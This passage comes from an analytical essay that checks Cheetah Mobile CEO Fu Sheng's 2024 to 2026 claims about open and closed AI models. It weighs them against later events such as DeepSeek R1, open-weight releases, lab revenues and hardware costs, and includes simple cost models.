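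In the July interview Fu took the delay of GPT-5 until the following year as a sign that this approach was in difficulty. He said that going further meant connecting 100,000 "computing units" (presumably GPUs), while the United States was short of energy and there was no longer enough data. His claim that American cities were running out of electricity was an exaggeration, though finding power for such large clusters was a real problem. The delay was weak evidence, because a company can postpone a product for many reasons. Fu said openly that "for us, this slowdown is beneficial," because it gave application developers time to catch up. He also saw more room for small open models that run on a customer's own devices.

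Whether a slowdown narrows the gap depends on whom it slows. If closed models lead by *G*₀ today and improve at a rate *r*c while open models improve at *r*o, the gap after time *t* is

*G* = *G*₀ + (*r*c − *r*o) × *t*

Li expected *r*c to stay higher because revenue pays for chips and talent. Fu gave reasons for *r*c to fall, but the same shortages of power, chips and data could reduce *r*o by as much or more, because open developers need them too. Open developers in China also faced American restrictions on advanced chips. In Fu's favour, a follower can usually reach a known level more cheaply than the leader did, because it can copy methods that work and even train on the leader's answers, as OrionStar partly did. A slowdown at the top therefore probably brings followers closer, but it gives them no particular way to overtake the leader.

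By November Fu was putting more weight on data. He told the media event that the best chances of a breakthrough lay in high-quality data and in frameworks for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The reasoning is that chips and algorithms give no lasting advantage because competitors can get similar ones, while good data is hard to copy.

That reasoning doesn't clearly favour open models. If the data that matters comes from watching people use a model, large providers such as Baidu have the advantage. Li told his staff in September that hundreds of millions of people were expressing their needs to Baidu's apps every day. If the data that matters is specialist data from companies' own files, those companies have the advantage. A hospital or a bank could fine-tune an open model on its records and get results that no general provider can match.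 This was good for a business like Cheetah's, which helps clients do that work, but the hospital would have no reason to share the fine-tuned model with the open model's developer or anyone else.

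## From DeepSeek to December 2026: his later statements and how his claims held up

Two months after Fu's November speech, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to the best OpenAI was then selling. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before answering, which helps with mathematics and programming. DeepSeek said that R1's test scores rivalled those of OpenAI's closed reasoning model o1 and beat them in some areas. According to Caixin's *Open Source Success Drives Openness in the Global AI Race* (2025), DeepSeek charged between one twenty-fifth and one fiftieth of OpenAI's price. That price was for DeepSeek's hosted service, so customers who paid it were still renting a model and sending their data to another company.

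Baidu and OpenAI both moved toward open models in 2025. Baidu, whose founder had seen little commercial use for open models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models on 30 June. In April, the investor Alfred Chuang (庄思浩, 2025) had already linked Baidu's shift to DeepSeek in *为什么开源对确保人工智能领域的竞争至关重要？* ("Why is open source vital to competition in AI?"). He also wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought his company might be on the wrong side of history. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI战略重大转变* ("A major shift in OpenAI's strategy"), reported that Altman had promised an open model within months, OpenAI's first since GPT-2 in 2019.

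OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters, most of them compressed to about 4 bits each, and fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. A company could now run an OpenAI model on the kind of server Fu had recommended in 2024, though OpenAI kept its strongest models closed.

### Fu's forecast

Fu's first earnings call after R1 was Cheetah Mobile's *CMCM Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, on 26 March 2025. He said he had always thought that open models "won't be inferior to so-called closed models" and expected this to become more and more obvious. The English is a machine translation, and the transcript identifies the speaker only as a company representative, but he refers to his own interviews and is almost certainly Fu.

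This is his clearest forecast on record. He predicts that open models will catch up with closed ones, not that they will beat them. This goes further than his cautious remarks of July 2024, so "always" is an exaggeration.

He reasoned that a shortage of computing power pushes developers to find better algorithms. R1 fits this claim, but the advantage is hard to keep because DeepSeek published its methods, and a closed developer with more chips can use them too.

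Fu thought R1's low price mattered less than the fact that a top model was open and free. He said Chinese start-ups building applications had not been able to use the top models before, and now they had something almost as good. These companies had therefore never really been choosing between a cheap open model and an expensive closed one. Access is a stronger argument for open models than the "stupid tax", though it applies mainly in China.

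He also predicted that there might be very few LLM companies in future, or none, and that nearly everyone would build applications. On a 19 June call, he suggested OpenAI as one possible survivor (Cheetah Mobile, 2025), so he was not predicting that open models would put the closed developers out of business.

### What his own company uses

Cheetah, at least, followed his advice about not training models. Fu said in June 2025 that it would not develop its own model where a suitable open one existed, because for private deployment the open one works the same way and saves a lot of money. He thought a single company could hardly compete with "so many geeks worldwide". Cheetah had stopped pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, on two models. The translation is garbled, but they appear to be a 14-billion-parameter model and the mixture-of-experts model he had mentioned a year earlier.

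In Cheetah Mobile's *CMCM Q2 2025 Earnings Call*, its chief financial officer, Thomas Ren, said that giving up foundation models had significantly reduced spending on infrastructure. He noted that research and development had fallen from 39% to 24% of the AI segment's revenue in a year. But the segment's revenue grew 86% over that year, so its research spending rose by about 14%. Either the company put its savings on computing into other work, or other costs grew faster.

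Cheetah also uses closed models. Fu told analysts in June 2025 that a company building a product could buy access to GPT through an API. He compared models to power stations, since a product can switch to a better supplier. On Cheetah Mobile's November earnings call, he said that its voice robot was integrated with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed Google model, and that Google Cloud had featured the robot at a conference (*CMCM Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). Fu had said in June that response speed mattered most for a robot, because a visitor may leave if a reply takes five seconds. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, which may be why Cheetah chose it.

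By March 2026 Fu was telling investors that Cheetah relied on "open ecosystems and leading APIs". He had spent much of the Chinese New Year holiday experimenting with OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. He began with one agent that could barely complete basic tasks and ended with a team of agents that wrote and sent personalised greetings to more than 600 colleagues. Cheetah then built a product called EasyClaw on the same software (Cheetah Mobile, 2026). Although OpenClaw is open-source, its agents can run on any model, open or closed.

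EasyClaw customers buy points and spend them on tokens. Cheetah gets the tokens from Chinese model developers and, for overseas models, through partners such as Google and Amazon. Fu said Cheetah was not yet seeking a profit on the tokens. In Cheetah Mobile's *CMCM Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, he said daily token use had grown more than 20-fold since January. The cloud and AI infrastructure business brought in 22.2% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Cheetah Mobile Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). That is about RMB59 million, compared with about RMB54 million from robotics.

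In 2024 Fu warned companies against sending their data to a model on someone else's servers, and Cheetah now earns money when they do. This gives him a commercial interest in hosted models as well as in private copies of open ones, though it doesn't make his earlier argument wrong.

There is little record of his views on particular models. In the English transcripts of these calls, he discusses DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Claude, but not Qwen or Kimi. The transcripts for September and November 2025 omit management's answers to analysts.

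### How far behind open models are

In June 2026 Fu estimated that Chinese models were about half a year behind American ones, and he saw no sign of either side pulling away. He was comparing countries, but most of the leading Chinese models were open and most of the leading American ones were closed, so his estimate falls slightly short of his claim that open models "won't be inferior".

His estimate looks about right. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, on 4 November 2026. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that by 3 December K3.1 Pro led all open models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. The best open models were still some months behind the best closed ones on sale, and the leading closed laboratories had stronger models they had not released.

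How much a six-month lag matters depends on how fast the best models are improving. If the length of the jobs they can finish doubles every four months, it grows about 2.8 times in six months. When the best closed model can do a job that takes a person 20 hours, a model six months behind can do one that takes about 7. At that rate, the difference in hours keeps growing even if the lag stays at six months for years.

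For many customers, 7 hours is enough. Fu said in June that models below the top level were achieving very good results on everyday tasks, and by then he had better evidence for this than in 2024. Ang (2025), in *中国注重AI开源“扩散”* ("China focuses on the 'diffusion' of open-source AI"), a report for Fortune's Chinese edition, describes how Airbnb, an American company that could have bought any closed model, had begun using Qwen. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the model good, fast and cheap.

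The supply of good open models is less certain because Alibaba, the most important supplier of open models for fine-tuning, is keeping its best model closed. Bloomberg (November 2026) reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that the company launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights. Alibaba said the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

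### The slowdown that did not come

Fu's doubts about scaling have held up worst. In July 2024 he took GPT-5's delay as a sign that the leaders were running into trouble. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In September 2026 its GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics on which the best score had been about 5% in July 2025 (QbitAI, September 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*).

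He was right that the supply of internet text was limited, but developers found a way to improve models with little new text. Models such as o1 and R1 learn partly by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. This method requires suitable problems and a great deal of computing.

Fu changed his mind without saying much about it. In March 2025 he said that reasoning models had made the technology ready for large-scale use. By June 2026 he was telling analysts that non-technical departments at Cheetah were writing their own internal software with AI. Much of what they made the year before had been good only for demonstrations.

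In 2024 he had hoped that progress at the top would slow, letting open models and application developers catch up. The leaders advanced quickly instead, but open models still stayed only roughly half a year behind. His conclusion that neither open nor closed models would fall far behind has therefore held up, even though one of his main reasons for it was wrong. Copying is probably a better explanation, since it helps followers however fast the leaders move.

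### Who still pays for closed models

Anthropic's revenue is hardest to explain for anyone who thinks paid closed models are a swindle. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Some of Anthropic's customers may be wasting their money, like the company in Fu's 2024 example that paid millions for something its employees couldn't use. But companies like that are unlikely to account for a twelvefold increase when they could download cheap open models instead.

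Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after an operating profit the quarter before. The loss was about 3% of revenue, and the company mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. So the problem was the cost of serving customers rather than a lack of them. It is unclear from these figures whether selling closed models will be reliably profitable.

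In June 2026 Fu attributed Claude's rise to its coding application, which he said does the work instead of only giving advice through an API. This fits his view that applications matter more than models, but it fits his case for open models less well, because Anthropic makes both the application and the model and can train the model to suit the application. An outside company can build a coding application on an open model, but it has to use the model as released or pay to fine-tune it.

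His forecast that only a few model companies will survive is still unresolved. Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others were still developing models in 2026.

### What the usage figures count

Open models have spread much as Fu expected. People have now derived about 300,000 models from Qwen, according to Wang Tiezhen (王铁震), who ran the Asia-Pacific community at Hugging Face until May 2026. That is three times the figure for February 2025. Wang says in DeepTech's *对话前Hugging Face王铁震* (2026) ("A conversation with Wang Tiezhen, formerly of Hugging Face") that the number may need breaking down.

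Wang also gives a more convincing account of Fu's "army of ants" than Fu did. Researchers told him that they like Qwen because it improves a lot when they fine-tune it. So many people have done this that recipes are easy to find online, and someone who switches to another model has to work everything out again. Developers of free software for running models also help. They often receive test weights days or weeks before a release so that the new model works in familiar tools on the first day.

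The more people use Qwen, the easier it becomes for the next person to use, even if no feedback reaches Alibaba and the model never improves. This is an advantage for open models, though it favours whichever one is already popular.

Fu's evidence in 2026 was that calls to some Chinese open models had risen significantly, which he attributed to value for money. A call is a request to a model on a server, and the calls that outsiders can count mostly go to hosted services. They show that customers like open models at the price, but not that companies are running private copies, as Fu had advised. Private copies are hard to count, and downloads are not a much better guide, since one company may download a model many times and another may never use its copy.

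### Larger open models and cheaper closed ones

Wang, who spent three years helping Chinese developers launch open models, asked publicly in 2026 whether this was their "darkest hour". Two of his reasons bear on Fu's case. The leading open models have become too big for ordinary developers to run, and closed providers' cheaper products are cutting into what he calls the "sweet spot" of open models.

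In 2022, a gaming graphics card could run Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model. Wang says that a current large language model won't run even on eight H100s, and that a developer has to rent eight B300s, Nvidia's newer and larger chips. Renting has also become harder and more expensive, because owners can earn more by using the chips themselves.

The memory figures support him. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek's R1 was already slightly too big for them in January 2025, because its 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8-bit precision, the format in which DeepSeek released most of them. Eight B300s have about 2,300 gigabytes. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, they cost about $29,000 a month, nearly ten times as much as the server in the earlier break-even example. The break-even volume for a private copy rises in proportion.

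The design of these models makes the problem worse for a company that runs its own copy. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This reduces the computation, but all the parameters have to stay in memory because the next token may use different ones. A company with a private copy pays for all of that memory itself, while a provider spreads the cost over thousands of customers.

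Price per token is also the wrong thing to compare when models fail at different rates. Suppose that one attempt at a task costs *a*, that the model succeeds with probability *s*, and that each failure costs the company *h* in staff time to notice and clear up. If it keeps trying until the model succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance, a completed task costs on average

*C* = (*a* + (1 − *s*) × *h*) / *s*

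In another invented example, an open model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a closed one costs $0.50 and succeeds 95% of the time.

| Cost of each failure | Open model | Closed model | Closed model at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.13 | $0.53 | $0.26 |
| $1 | $0.38 | $0.58 | $0.32 |
| $5 | $1.38 | $0.79 | $0.53 |

The open model is clearly cheaper when a failure costs nothing, for example when a program can check the answer at once. When a failure takes up $5 of somebody's time, the closed model is cheaper, even though each attempt costs five times as much. The row in between shows the case Wang is worried about, where a price cut by the closed provider is enough to make its model the cheaper one.

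Wang also has a commercial interest. He now works for Inferact, which the core developers of the model-running software vLLM founded to make open models easier to use. The company can sell more if open models are hard to run. But he isn't arguing for closed models. He thinks the existing open ones would be good enough even if nobody improved them again, which is very close to what Fu said in November 2024.

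A company can still run a small open model with 30 billion parameters on a single GPU, as Fu recommended in June 2024, and today's small models are much better than the ones he was selling then. But his two best claims no longer apply to the same models, because the open models within half a year of the leaders need a rack of expensive hardware, while those that fit on a client's own server are further behind.

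Wang advises open developers to stop chasing leaderboards and quickly work out how to make money. Robin Li said much the same in April 2024. Whether open developers can make money matters more to Fu now than it did then, because Cheetah has stopped pre-training its own models and depends on other companies to keep giving theirs away.
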